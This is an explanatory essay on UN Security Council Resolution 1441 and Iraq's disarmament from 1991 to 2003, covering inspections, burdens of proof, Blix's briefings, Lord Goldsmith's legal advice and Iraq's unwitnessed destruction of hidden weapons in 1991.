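# UN Security Council Resolution 1441 and the demand that Iraq prove its own disarmament

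## Iraq's disarmament obligations, 1991 to 2003

On 8 November 2002 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to meet disarmament obligations dating from the end of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq replied that it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. UN inspectors returned on 27 November and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*, carried out more than 900 inspections at more than 500 sites before they left on 18 March 2003. They found no such weapons, but they could not confirm that Iraq had none. On 19 March the United States began its invasion, joined by British, Australian and Polish troops.

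Iraq's denial was largely true. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for prohibited weapons and issued its main report on 30 September 2004. Charles Duelfer, the CIA's special adviser to the group, told a Senate committee a week later that the stocks "do not exist", according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004). In its key findings, which open with *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the group concluded that Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. It found no credible evidence of new production afterwards.

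Iraq's central claim, that it held no stockpile, was correct, but its disarmament was incomplete and its officials were still lying about other things. The Iraq Survey Group thought that Iraq had probably destroyed its bulk biological agent, but lacked the evidence to document complete destruction. In 2003 it recovered seed stocks (the cultures from which a laboratory can grow more agent) that an Iraqi official had kept. Until the war, officials continued to give the UN an account of the biological agent that they knew was false. Iraqi engineers had also drawn up plans for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, far beyond the permitted limit, and the intelligence service ran laboratories that Iraq never declared. Saddam hoped to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended.

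### The terms of the ceasefire

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which passed on 3 April by twelve votes to one, made the formal ceasefire effective only when Iraq accepted its terms. Iraq accepted them three days later.

Those terms obliged Iraq to give up all its chemical and biological weapons, the agents used in them and the plants that produced them, along with every ballistic missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq also had to agree never to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, and to place any material usable in such weapons under the exclusive control of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the other weapons.

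Iraq first had to submit a declaration of its prohibited items within fifteen days, giving their locations, amounts and types. Inspectors would then verify the declaration by comparing it with what they could establish for themselves from visits, records, interviews and samples. UNSCOM could also pick sites that Iraq had not listed. Finally, Iraq would hand over the chemical and biological items to UNSCOM for disposal and destroy its missiles under UNSCOM's supervision.

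Supervision matters because it leaves a record. Inspectors who watch a state destroy a hundred bombs can cross them off its declaration on their own authority. If the state destroys the bombs with no outsider present, inspectors still have to look for them, even though they no longer exist.

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true and complete if it leaves nothing out, and inspectors can check correctness far more easily than completeness. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA examined the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and affirmed that none had gone to military use. Many people took this as an all-clear, as New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq* recounts, but after the war the agency's inspectors uncovered a weapons programme that had employed thousands of scientists.

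Economic sanctions put pressure on Iraq to disarm. The UN Security Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would end once the Council had approved a fund to compensate victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. The ban had no expiry date, and any of the five permanent members could veto a finding that Iraq had complied, so one member's doubts were enough to keep the ban in force.

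The Council expected Iraq's disarmament to be quick, but the inspectors stayed for more than seven years. The Council allowed forty-five days to draw up a plan and, after approval, forty-five more to set up UNSCOM and for Iraq to surrender the weapons. A separate plan provided for long-term monitoring so that Iraq could not rebuild what it had given up.

### UNSCOM and the IAEA at work

In its first declaration, delivered on 18 April 1991, Iraq listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denied having any biological weapons programme. According to the United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work, Iraq changed its account in stages. In August 1991 it told the first biological inspection team that it had done research "for defensive military purposes". In July 1995, faced with evidence UNSCOM had gathered, it admitted an offensive programme but denied having put any biological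 agent into weapons. The next month General Hussein Kamel, who had run all of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons.

Iraq's accounts of its missiles and chemical weapons changed in much the same way. In March 1992 Iraq declared 89 more missiles and further chemical weapons, and said it had secretly destroyed most of them the summer before. According to New Lines Magazine, Iraq generally declared what it thought outsiders already knew, and amended its story when someone confronted it with contrary evidence.

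Iraq also physically obstructed inspectors. In June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them away from vehicles carrying nuclear equipment. That September an IAEA team found papers on the nuclear weapons effort. The team refused to give them up and spent four days in a car park, until the Council's president threatened enforcement. In September 1997 inspectors waiting to enter a site filmed people inside it burning documents and tipping the ash into a river.

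The disarmament nevertheless worked in the sense that many weapons were destroyed in front of witnesses. Sharon Squassoni, an analyst at the research service of the US Congress, gave the totals in *Iraq* (2003), a report she updated a week before the invasion. UNSCOM and the IAEA had made almost 300 inspections at over 1,000 facilities, and inspectors had destroyed 38,500 munitions, 480,000 litres of chemical agent and 1.8 million litres of the chemicals for making it. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al-Hakam, the main biological weapons plant. After that, the dispute was mostly over whether Iraq had made more than it admitted, and where the difference had gone.

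Kamel's defection hardened the dispute, although both sides drew sensible conclusions from it. Iraq handed over a large store of documents, which it said he had hidden on a chicken farm, and these proved that it had deceived the inspectors for years. The inspectors asked what other documents existed. According to the ISG's later assessment, as summarised in Arms Control Today, Iraq concluded that cooperation brought closer scrutiny, longer sanctions and the threat of war.

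### The end of inspections in December 1998

Iraq suspended cooperation with UNSCOM in August 1998 and on 31 October stopped all of UNSCOM's work, including monitoring. According to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology, UNSCOM told the Council on 4 November that it could no longer offer any level of assurance about Iraq's compliance. The next day the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1205, which condemned the halt as a flagrant violation of Resolution 687 (United Nations, 1998). On 14 November, under threat of air strikes, Iraq promised full cooperation, and inspections resumed three days later.

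A month later, the two inspection bodies reported on Iraq's conduct, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan sent both reports to the Council with his *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998). The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, wrote that Iraq had provided the cooperation his teams needed. Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM, wrote that Iraq had not done so for UNSCOM, though he granted that most monitoring visits had gone smoothly. UNSCOM had asked for twelve sets of documents. Iraq answered one request, with 64 pages that on a first look did not contain what UNSCOM wanted, and said that the other documents did not exist, could not be found or were irrelevant.

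Butler did not believe Iraq's claim that it had no more records, because inspectors had repeatedly found papers that Iraq had said were gone, or Iraq had later produced them itself. He concluded that relevant records must still exist, and that Iraq's claim to have disarmed "cannot be accepted without further verification". This was a fair inference from Iraq's conduct, but it meant that an Iraqi official who really had no papers could not help Iraq's case by saying so.

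Annan offered the Council three options, one of which was to give Iraq more time. The bombing began the next day. The United States and Britain struck over 100 targets in an operation that, according to the Arms Control Association, they had ordered on 13 December in anticipation of a negative report. Butler, the chief inspector, had already withdrawn his staff. Inter Press Service reported at the time that he told reporters they could not do their work adequately, and that Annan confirmed the US ambassador had advised the withdrawal. The common claim that Iraq expelled the inspectors that December is therefore wrong, but Iraq did then refuse to have them back for almost four years.

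Governments that opposed the bombing blamed Butler's report for it. In remarks collected by the Acronym Institute, Butler replied that the report was "honest, factual and objective" and not written to suit American purposes. The early date of the attack order is awkward for Washington and London, but it does not show that Butler's account of the missing documents was false.

### Resolution 1284 and a new commission

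UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. Press allegations that it had served as a cover for espionage had damaged it badly, and on 17 December 1999 the Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced it with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) contains the resolution and the speeches about it. UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's archives and unfinished tasks. Its staff were to be international civil servants, answerable to the UN and not to their own governments. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA until 1997, became its chairman.

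The old arrangement had been vague about what Iraq had to do and had offered no relief until Iraq had done all of it. The Council also tried to fix these two faults. Within sixty days of starting work in Iraq, UNMOVIC and the IAEA were each to list the key remaining disarmament tasks, and what each task required of Iraq had to be "clearly defined and precise". The Council also stated its intention to suspend the civilian trade sanctions, for 120 days at a time, if Iraq cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days once the new monitoring system was running. To qualify, Iraq would need to make progress on the tasks but not complete them. A negative report from either inspection chief would end the suspension on the fifth working day after the report, unless the Council decided otherwise.

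Eleven Council members voted for Resolution 1284, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. The Chinese ambassador asked why Iraq would comply if it could see no light at the end of the tunnel. The American representative said that Iraq's record of "cheat and retreat" meant it could not expect the benefit of the doubt. Both had a point, and the resolution did not settle their disagreement because the Council had left "key remaining disarmament tasks" and "cooperated in all respects" undefined, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* noted.

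Iraq did not let UNMOVIC in. By then it had less need of the bargain. Oil sales through a UN humanitarian programme, smuggling and kickbacks had revived its finances, and the Iraq Survey Group judged that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping sanctions in practice. The sixty days would only start when inspectors began work, so nobody wrote the precise list of tasks.

### From Resolution 1441 to the invasion

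Blix and Annan met Iraqi officials three times between March and July 2002 but failed to get the inspectors back. The prospect of invasion changed Iraq's position. On 12 September President George W. Bush told the UN that it should enforce its resolutions, and strongly implied that the United States would act if it did not. Four days later Iraq agreed to readmit the inspectors. Resolution 1441 followed in November, with wider powers of inspection, a demand for a new and complete declaration, and a warning of "serious consequences".

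On 7 December Iraq submitted the declaration, some 12,000 pages long and much of it repeated from earlier ones, which maintained that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Blix and ElBaradei told the Council on 19 December that it contained little new information. Over the next three months, according to Squassoni's summary of their reports, they described Iraqi cooperation as good on process but lacking on substance, because Iraq gave inspectors access but did not produce evidence that would settle the old questions. The inspectors found one clear violation, the Al Samud II missile, which exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying it in early March. On 7 March ElBaradei reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

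The Council disagreed over how to interpret this. On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed that it declare that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. France and Russia replied the same day that there was no evidence of prohibited weapons, though they conceded that inspections could not go on indefinitely. They asked the inspectors for a programme of work defining each remaining task. The Arms Control Association points out that Resolution 1284 already required such a programme. On 17 March the United States gave up on winning a vote, and Annan announced the inspectors' withdrawal.

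Four days earlier Squassoni had described the disagreement to Congress as one about what counts as evidence of noncompliance. Some observers held that Iraq was in violation unless it proved that it had complied, which would make the gaps in its account reason enough to act. Others held that someone first had to prove that Iraq was producing weapons, in which case the gaps would only be a reason to keep looking.

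The 1991 procedure was little help by 2002 because it was designed for a state with weapons to hand over. Iraq by then had no stockpile to declare and, apart from some missiles, nothing to destroy in front of inspectors. A government that had kept an agreement not to train certain AI models would be in a similar position, because it would have no prohibited model to surrender. What evidence can others fairly ask for from a state that says it has nothing, and what may they conclude if the state cannot provide it?

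## What Resolution 1441 required Iraq to show

During the Iraq crisis, diplomats argued over which side bore the "burden of proof". Lawyers use that phrase for two different things, and treat how strong the evidence must be as a separate question. A dispute between a landlord and a tenant shows how the three differ.

Suppose a lease forbids dogs. When the tenant moves out, the landlord withholds her deposit because he thinks she kept one, and they go to an adjudicator. The burden of production is the duty to put forward evidence on a question. If the landlord bears it, he must offer evidence, such as photographs of a scratched door, before the tenant has to answer. If the tenant bears it, she must go first, perhaps with a neighbour who never heard any barking. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question undecided. Suppose a pushchair might have scratched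 the door and the neighbour was often away, so the adjudicator cannot tell whether there was a dog. Whoever bears the burden of persuasion then goes without the money. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the adjudicator accepts a claim. Some adjudicators would accept "more likely than not", while others would want to be nearly certain.

Adverse inference means treating a party's failure to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would harm it. If the tenant had a camera by her front door and will not hand over the recordings, the adjudicator may reasonably suspect that they show a dog. That suspicion should be much weaker if the camera erases its recordings every week, because an honest tenant would then have nothing to hand over either. It should also be weaker if she might be hiding something else, such as a lodger the lease did not allow.

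A court has rules on these points before a case begins. The Security Council set some of these rules in Resolution 1441 and left the others undecided.

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The Council adopted the resolution by fifteen votes to none after weeks of bargaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) contains the full text and a summary of the speeches that followed the vote.

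In paragraph 1 the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, in particular because it had not cooperated with inspectors or completed the steps in Resolution 687. A material breach is a violation serious enough to put the terms of the 1991 ceasefire in question. After this decision, nobody had to prove again that Iraq had broken those terms. The Council based the finding on Iraq's conduct and did not find that Iraq possessed any weapons. A state without weapons could still have committed every violation in paragraph 1.

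Paragraph 2 gave Iraq a "final opportunity to comply" and set up a stronger inspection system to bring disarmament to "full and verified completion". Iraq had to have no weapons, and inspectors had to be able to confirm this. The second requirement was difficult for a state that had already destroyed its weapons.

Paragraph 3 gave Iraq thirty days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, with the precise location of any weapons, components, agents and equipment. Iraq also had to declare chemical, biological and nuclear work that it said was unrelated to weapons. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian ambassador, said after the vote that the sponsors had agreed not to treat late declaration of this civilian work as a violation.

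These requirements placed a burden of production on Iraq, and later paragraphs added to it. Paragraph 5 required Iraq to give inspectors immediate access to any site, record or vehicle they chose, and to let them interview anyone in private, outside Iraq if they wished. Paragraph 6 made binding a letter that Blix and ElBaradei had sent to an Iraqi general in October 2002 to settle practical arrangements for inspections. The letter barred Iraq from destroying prohibited items or records unless inspectors were present, to prevent a repeat of the unwitnessed destruction of 1991. Paragraph 7 required Iraq to name everyone who had ever worked on the weapons programmes.

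Taken literally, paragraph 3 required Iraq to make a true statement, which a government with no weapons could do by saying so and describing its old programmes honestly. The duty to support that statement comes from the word "verified" in paragraph 2 and from paragraph 9, in which the Council demanded that Iraq cooperate "immediately, unconditionally, and actively". Blix read paragraph 9 as a duty to produce evidence, and it is hard to see how inspectors could otherwise verify a bare denial. But the word "evidence" does not appear in any of the resolution's fourteen paragraphs, and the Council had not said what kind of evidence it wanted or how much.

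Paragraph 4, on new violations, is ambiguous. The Council decided that "false statements or omissions" in the declaration "and" a failure to comply and cooperate fully "shall constitute a further material breach". This could mean that either one is a breach by itself, or that a faulty declaration is a breach only if Iraq also fails to cooperate. The United Nations summary issued the same day treated any false statement or omission as a breach. The difference matters because the declaration was thousands of pages long, and almost any document of that size contains a mistake.

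To show that Iraq had left a weapon out of its declaration, an accuser had to show that the weapon existed. A gap in Iraq's accounts did not show this, because a state that had destroyed its weapons and kept no records would leave the same gap. A failure to cooperate was easier to establish, since an accuser could point to Iraq's conduct without finding any weapon. Missing evidence could therefore count as a breach only as a failure to cooperate.

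Paragraph 11 required Blix and ElBaradei to notify the Council immediately of any interference by Iraq or failure to comply. Under paragraph 12, the Council would meet to "consider the situation" on receiving a report under paragraph 4 "or" paragraph 11. A commentary from Oxford University Press, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441 (2002)* (2018), takes the "or" to mean that individual governments could report violations too. The American ambassador said so on the day of the vote, while France, Russia and China mentioned only the inspectors. Governments that accused Iraq had a much lighter duty to produce evidence than Iraq did, since paragraph 10 only requested that they pass on what they knew. In paragraph 13, the Council recalled that it had repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences", but it did not say what those were or who would decide whether to impose them.

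The Council did not assign the burden of persuasion, and who bore it depends on the decision being made. Iraq bore it on the lifting of sanctions, since any remaining doubt kept the oil embargo in place. The Council had not said who would lose if the evidence was inconclusive on a finding of further breach or a decision to use force.

Resolution 1441 set no standard of proof for either decision. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, told reporters in December that Iraq must offer "100 per cent cooperation", according to UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002). That describes how Iraq had to behave, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to believe a denial.

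### The declaration of 7 December 2002

Iraq submitted its 12,000-page declaration a day before the deadline. Blix (2002), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, traced most of the weapons material to earlier documents. The biological part was essentially a rearranged version of Iraq's September 1997 declaration, and the chemical and missile parts followed declarations from 1996. Iraq had added a fuller account of what became of the ingredients for its chemical agents, which Blix thought might help, and much about its recent missile work. It had supplied few new documents about the old weapons.

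The nuclear part of Iraq's declaration filled seven volumes. In the IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"* (2002), ElBaradei reported no substantive change from Iraq's 1998 declaration and no new documents on the points the agency had asked Iraq to clarify, such as weapons design. The repetition mattered less here because the 1998 account was already consistent with what the agency had learned from its own inspections. ElBaradei could not yet confirm Iraq's claim that nothing had changed since the inspectors left in 1998.

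Iraq appeared to have deliberately left out a table of its imports of growth media, the nutrients in which a laboratory grows bacteria such as anthrax. It had given the table to a UN panel in February 1999, but when it resubmitted the same document in December 2002, the table was missing and the pages had been renumbered. The table covered some 650 kilograms of growth media. Blix (2003) told the Council on 27 January, in *An Update on Inspection*, that this was enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Iraq's foreign minister had written that Iraq had declared all its imports of growth media. Blix said of this claim, "This is not evidence." Inspectors could prove the omission because Iraq had supplied the table in 1999, but the omission did not show that Iraq still had any anthrax.

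Some Council members had only a day to study an edited version of Iraq's declaration before they met on 19 December. The inspection bodies had produced this version first, and the IAEA had cut information that could help others build nuclear weapons. Syria's ambassador said he could not evaluate a declaration that the ten elected members had not received in full. John Negroponte, the American ambassador, announced the same day that the declaration contained "material omissions" which amounted to another material breach.

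### Blix on evidence and presumption

Blix told that meeting that he could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's claim to have no weapons. He said that most of the old issues were still open because Iraq's account lacked support, and only a few because inspectors had information that seemed to contradict it. Anthrax was one of those few. An unsupported account may still be true, but a real contradiction means that somebody's information is wrong.

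Iraqi officials replied that inspectors had gone wherever they liked and found nothing, which they took as confirmation. Blix (2003) answered them on 9 January in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*. He said that a court may acquit someone of possessing illegal weapons for lack of evidence, but a state that has used such weapons needs "solid evidence" if it wants others to be confident that it has none left. He added that inspectors could not close a file on the ground that Iraq "cannot prove the negative". Unless the evidence gave "a high degree of assurance", they would have to report that the item's absence was not assured.

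Blix was right that Iraq was asking for more than an acquittal. Criminal courts acquit in doubtful cases because they would rather free a guilty person than imprison an innocent one, so an acquittal does not certify that the accused did nothing. Iraq wanted the inspectors to certify that it had no weapons. Blix placed the burden of producing evidence on Iraq, but when Iraq did not meet it, he generally declined to infer that it had weapons. He reported instead that their absence was "not assured", which left the question open.

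On 27 January 2003, after Iraqi officials had asked for the benefit of the doubt, Hans Blix said that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had prohibited items nor that it had none. "Presumptions do not solve the problem," he said. Iraq could hand over any items that remained or give credible evidence that none did, and if it had none, only the second option was open to it.

Blix suggested many places to look for evidence, including budgets, letters of credit, shipping papers, production records and the memories of those involved. He thought a full list of former weapons staff could help Iraq, because finding those people in civilian jobs would lend some support to the claim that the programmes had ended. Iraq provided about 400 names and later added some 80, but UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500. Inspectors asked eleven people for private interviews in Baghdad, and none would speak without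 an Iraqi official present or away from the government's monitoring office. Blix acknowledged that they might simply want a witness to confirm they had said nothing to displease the authorities. Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed al-Douri, insisted that day that his government had "no hidden reports at all", according to the Acronym Institute's *UNMOVIC/IAEA Report to UN Security Council*.

Producing evidence could also make Iraq's position worse. In 1998 an UNSCOM inspector searching a safe at Iraqi air force headquarters found a document recording the bombs used in the war with Iran, but Iraqi officials took it from her. Iraq now gave it to UNMOVIC. It listed 13,000 chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared 19,500, which left 6,500 bombs and about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Blix welcomed the handover, and checking a declaration should reveal such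 discrepancies. But Iraqi officials deciding whether to look for more documents could see that the first important one had given Iraq another question to answer.

Blix returned to the 1,000 tonnes two and a half weeks later. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) told the Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," though he did not exclude the possibility. UNMOVIC's list of unresolved issues depends on the same distinction between an item that is unaccounted for and one that exists. Blix was less cautious about anthrax. In January he had cited "strong indications" that Iraq had made more than it declared and had kept some after the date it claimed to have destroyed it all. The Iraq Survey Group later thought that Iraq had probably destroyed its bulk agent.

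In the same February briefing, Blix acknowledged that Iraq might find it hard to provide the evidence in every case, but said that finding it was not the inspectors' task. By then Iraq had proposed using scientific analysis to measure the destroyed anthrax and some ingredients for the nerve agent VX, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could work out how much liquid Iraq had poured into the ground years before. Iraq had also named 83 people who took part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991, which Blix called useful.

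On 7 March he reasoned that if Iraq could list the participants in such detail, it must surely also have records of the quantities. The Acronym Institute's *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7* (2003) reproduces his speech and the others from that day. His inference was natural, but people can remember who worked with them on a job even if the records were lost long ago or never existed.

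Blix also questioned the evidence offered against Iraq. In February he said that inspectors could base their reports only on evidence they could examine themselves and present publicly, while governments had sources that inspectors could not see. Nine days earlier Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had shown the Council satellite images that he interpreted as signs that Iraq was cleaning up sites before inspections. Blix knew one of the sites, a munitions depot that Iraq had declared. He pointed out that the two pictures of it were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions there could just as easily have been routine.

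### How Council members read the resolution

No Council member disputed that Iraq was obliged to answer the Council's questions. German foreign minister Joschka Fischer, who opposed an invasion, said on 7 March that Iraq's cooperation did not yet fully meet UN demands. Members disagreed about what they could conclude from the missing answers and who was entitled to draw that conclusion.

The United States and Britain held that Iraq's failure to show that it had disarmed was itself a breach. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, set out the argument in the Council that day. All fifteen members had agreed in November that Iraq was in material breach and had given it a final opportunity to comply. Straw argued that Iraq had not taken that opportunity, since no minister now claimed that it was complying fully, actively and immediately. His argument did not depend on anyone finding a weapon.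 Powell said that the question was whether Iraq's leaders had decided to disarm, and that the Council must not let Iraq "shift the burden of proof onto the inspectors". His staff had counted nearly 30 cases in UNMOVIC's draft list of issues in which Iraq had refused to provide credible evidence, and 17 in which earlier inspectors had uncovered evidence against its claims.

The case that Iraq had not met its burden of production was strong. Only Iraq knew what it had done with its weapons, and it had spent years giving false accounts. Some of the violations Straw listed required no inference. For example, Iraq declared 231 missile engines when it had imported 380. Blix said that Iraq's recent steps, taken three to four months after the resolution, could not count as "immediate" cooperation.

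The argument was much weaker when its supporters inferred from Iraq's silence that it had weapons. Negroponte had said in December that it was for Iraq "to prove that there is some other explanation besides the obvious one". Straw called the restrictions on interviews the most incriminating evidence that Saddam had something to hide. Saddam probably did, but it need not have been a stockpile. Iraq had missile plans and undeclared laboratories to conceal, and a dictatorship has reasons to control what its scientists tell foreigners in any case.

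Straw also told the Council that Iraq already had "the answer book" and that "the truth takes only seconds to tell". Iraq had truthfully stated in its declaration that it had no stockpile, but the inspectors had no way to tell that this was true, and a faster answer would not have helped them.

France, Russia, China and Germany thought unanswered questions were a reason to continue inspecting. France's ambassador had said in December that the declaration did not remove the doubts about Iraq, and that the Council had created the inspection system to deal with such doubts. Lavrov argued that the Council should judge the declaration collectively, based on the inspectors' reports, and that individual members should not judge it themselves. He also noted that the many allegations against Iraq had come without evidence. By March the four governments could cite progress, and Russia wanted the Council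 to measure Iraq's cooperation against the programme of tasks it had asked the inspectors to draw up.

The drafting history supports the view that the Council should judge whether Iraq had complied. According to *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441 (2002)*, the first American and British draft, from September 2002, would have authorised force as soon as Iraq committed a further breach. France and Russia objected, and the sponsors removed that provision. After the vote, Negroponte and Greenstock assured the Council that the resolution contained no "automaticity", meaning that a breach would not trigger war by itself, and Greenstock said that the matter would return to the Council for discussion. However, Negroponte also said that if the Council failed to act, the resolution did not prevent any state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions.

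More time would not necessarily have produced proof. Straw objected that inspections with no firm end date would never achieve complete disarmament without full Iraqi cooperation. If the records of 1991 did not exist, some questions might have stayed open however long the inspectors worked. Blix thought resolving the key tasks would take months, "not years, nor weeks". He also reminded the Council that inspectors would continue monitoring afterwards and could raise the alarm if Iraq revived a programme. This partly answers Straw's objection, because monitoring can limit what a state does next even when its past actions cannot be established. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British investigation into the war, found that Iraqi cooperation was far from perfect but improving, and that diplomatic options remained in March 2003.

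The United States, Britain and Spain then tried to write the burden of persuasion into a new resolution. Under their revised draft of March, quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the legal basis for military action*, Iraq "will have failed" to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded otherwise by 17 March. If members could not agree, Iraq would be treated as having failed. Any permanent member could veto a favourable conclusion, so the United States or Britain could have produced that result alone. The sponsors never brought the draft to a vote, and the Council never adopted a rule for inconclusive evidence.

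### Lord Goldsmith's advice on the evidence needed

Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, sent his legal advice to the prime minister, Tony Blair, on 7 March, the day Straw and Powell addressed the Council. He wrote that the language of Resolution 1441 "leaves the position unclear" and that the safest legal course was a second resolution directly authorising force, according to JURIST's *Iraq war legal advice* (2005). Without one, Britain would have to argue that Iraq's breach had revived the authority to use force that the Council gave in 1990, when Iraq occupied Kuwait. Goldsmith warned that a court might well disagree and require a further Council decision.

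The Iraq Inquiry also quotes him as saying that the argument would hold only if there were "strong factual grounds" for concluding that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. He said the government would need "hard evidence of non-compliance and non-co-operation", and that the views of UNMOVIC and the IAEA would be "highly significant".

This nearly reversed the burden of proof that Powell wanted to keep on Iraq. Goldsmith required the government proposing to use force to make the case, and he set a standard of proof, which the Council had not done. That standard, "hard evidence", is imprecise, but a list of unanswered questions would not meet it.

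Under Goldsmith's test, Britain had to prove that Iraq had not complied or cooperated, but it did not have to prove that Iraq had weapons. Missing documents could therefore count against Iraq. A missing record would be hard evidence of non-cooperation if Britain could show that Iraq had it and was withholding it, but not if the record had never existed. It was difficult to tell from outside Iraq which was the case.

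On 7 March Goldsmith advised Blair to consider "extremely carefully" whether the evidence was compelling enough, given UNMOVIC's latest reporting, which was mixed. Blix had said Iraq's cooperation was reluctant at first and had accelerated since the end of January, but he could not yet judge the value of that change. The advice left the judgement on the evidence to Blair, whose government was proposing to act on it. On 17 March Goldsmith stated in a written answer to Parliament that authority to use force "exists from the combined effect" of the resolutions of 1990, 1991 and 2002.

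## The weapons Iraq destroyed secretly in 1991

In July 1991 Iraq began to destroy weapons that it had hidden from the United Nations, with no inspector present and, by its own later account, without writing anything down. This unilateral destruction eliminated most of the hidden weapons, along with most of the evidence Iraq would later need to prove it had disarmed. Many of the records that inspectors were still requesting in 2003 concerned that summer.

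### What Iraq declared and what it kept back

Iraq scattered its weapons before the Gulf War. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document completed two weeks before the invasion, the authorities told every weapons plant to move its dangerous materials elsewhere by 15 January 1991, two days before the war started. Bombing destroyed the main chemical weapons plants and thousands of chemical bombs and rockets, but some of what the Iraqis had moved survived. Iraq kept equipment for making chemical bombs in a sugar factory in Mosul during the war. So when the Security Council demanded that April that Iraq declare its weapons, it held weapons in places that inspectors did not know about.

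Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, decided how to respond. In *Cheaters Dilemma*, a talk based on captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi scientists, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023) says that the scientists advised him to declare everything. They reasoned that inspectors would be free to go anywhere and could hardly miss programmes that employed thousands of people. Kamel overruled them. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on Saddam's recordings of his own meetings, he told the scientist preparing the nuclear disclosure, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already."

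Iraq had used missiles and chemical weapons against Iran, so it could not deny having had them, and it declared some. UNSCOM later found that Iraq had declared 48 operational missiles and left 85 undeclared, nearly two thirds of the force. (These figures are slightly lower than the 53 and 89 missiles in Iraq's declarations, probably because UNSCOM left out missiles that did not work.) Iraq had declared 30 "special" warheads, the kind that carry chemical or biological agent, and left 45 undeclared. UNSCOM estimated that more than half of the chemical weapons were undeclared, and Braut-Hegghammer puts their number in the thousands. Iraq had declared no biological weapons.

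Iraqi officials later told UNSCOM that they had kept these weapons for about two months after the ceasefire resolution because they thought Iraq's existence was in danger. The Iraq Survey Group, which questioned many of the same officials after the invasion, found that Iraq's leaders had also misjudged the inspections. Saddam expected sanctions to last three years at most, and his government thought it could wait them out by making limited concessions and hiding much of the rest.

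### The order of July 1991

The inspectors were more thorough than Iraq had expected. Iraq told UNSCOM that in early July Kamel ordered the destruction of the hidden weapons. The Iraq Survey Group traced the order to Saddam, who gave it to Kamel. The two accounts can both be true, though Iraq had a reason to name only Kamel after he defected and it began to blame him for the concealment.

The order covered missiles and launchers, bombs and warheads filled with chemical and biological agents, bulk agent, and the chemicals for making more. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process", and that it had not meant to mislead anyone. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the purpose was to conceal what Iraq had possessed. The Survey Group's explanation is more convincing, because Iraq kept quiet about the destruction until March 1992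 and denied until 1995 that it had ever had biological weapons. Several Iraqi officials also independently told inspectors that they had feared an attack if they disclosed weapons nobody knew about.

Saddam seems to have regarded the destruction as a concession. In a meeting he recorded in August 1991, he complained that he had given the Americans everything, including the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and had received "not even a piece of bread" in return. But the Americans did not know that he had destroyed the hidden weapons, so they could not reward him for it.

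In a letter to the Security Council on 17 November 1997, Iraq wrote that "no written and no visual records were kept" because nobody had foreseen that it would need to prove the destruction. This is a strange claim, since the ceasefire terms required Iraq to destroy its weapons under international supervision. It makes sense if Iraq never intended to tell anyone that these particular weapons had existed. A signed list of 45 destroyed warheads would have proved in 1991 that Iraq's declaration was false, although by 1997 it would have been some of the best evidence in Iraq's favour.

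Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons was hard to confirm because Iraq had destroyed the records too. A 2004 CIA review, quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, concluded that Iraq had got rid of most of the papers that could have confirmed what it did in the summer of 1991. Secrecy alone need not have prevented confirmation, since South Africa also dismantled its nuclear weapons in secret and inspectors later accepted its account.

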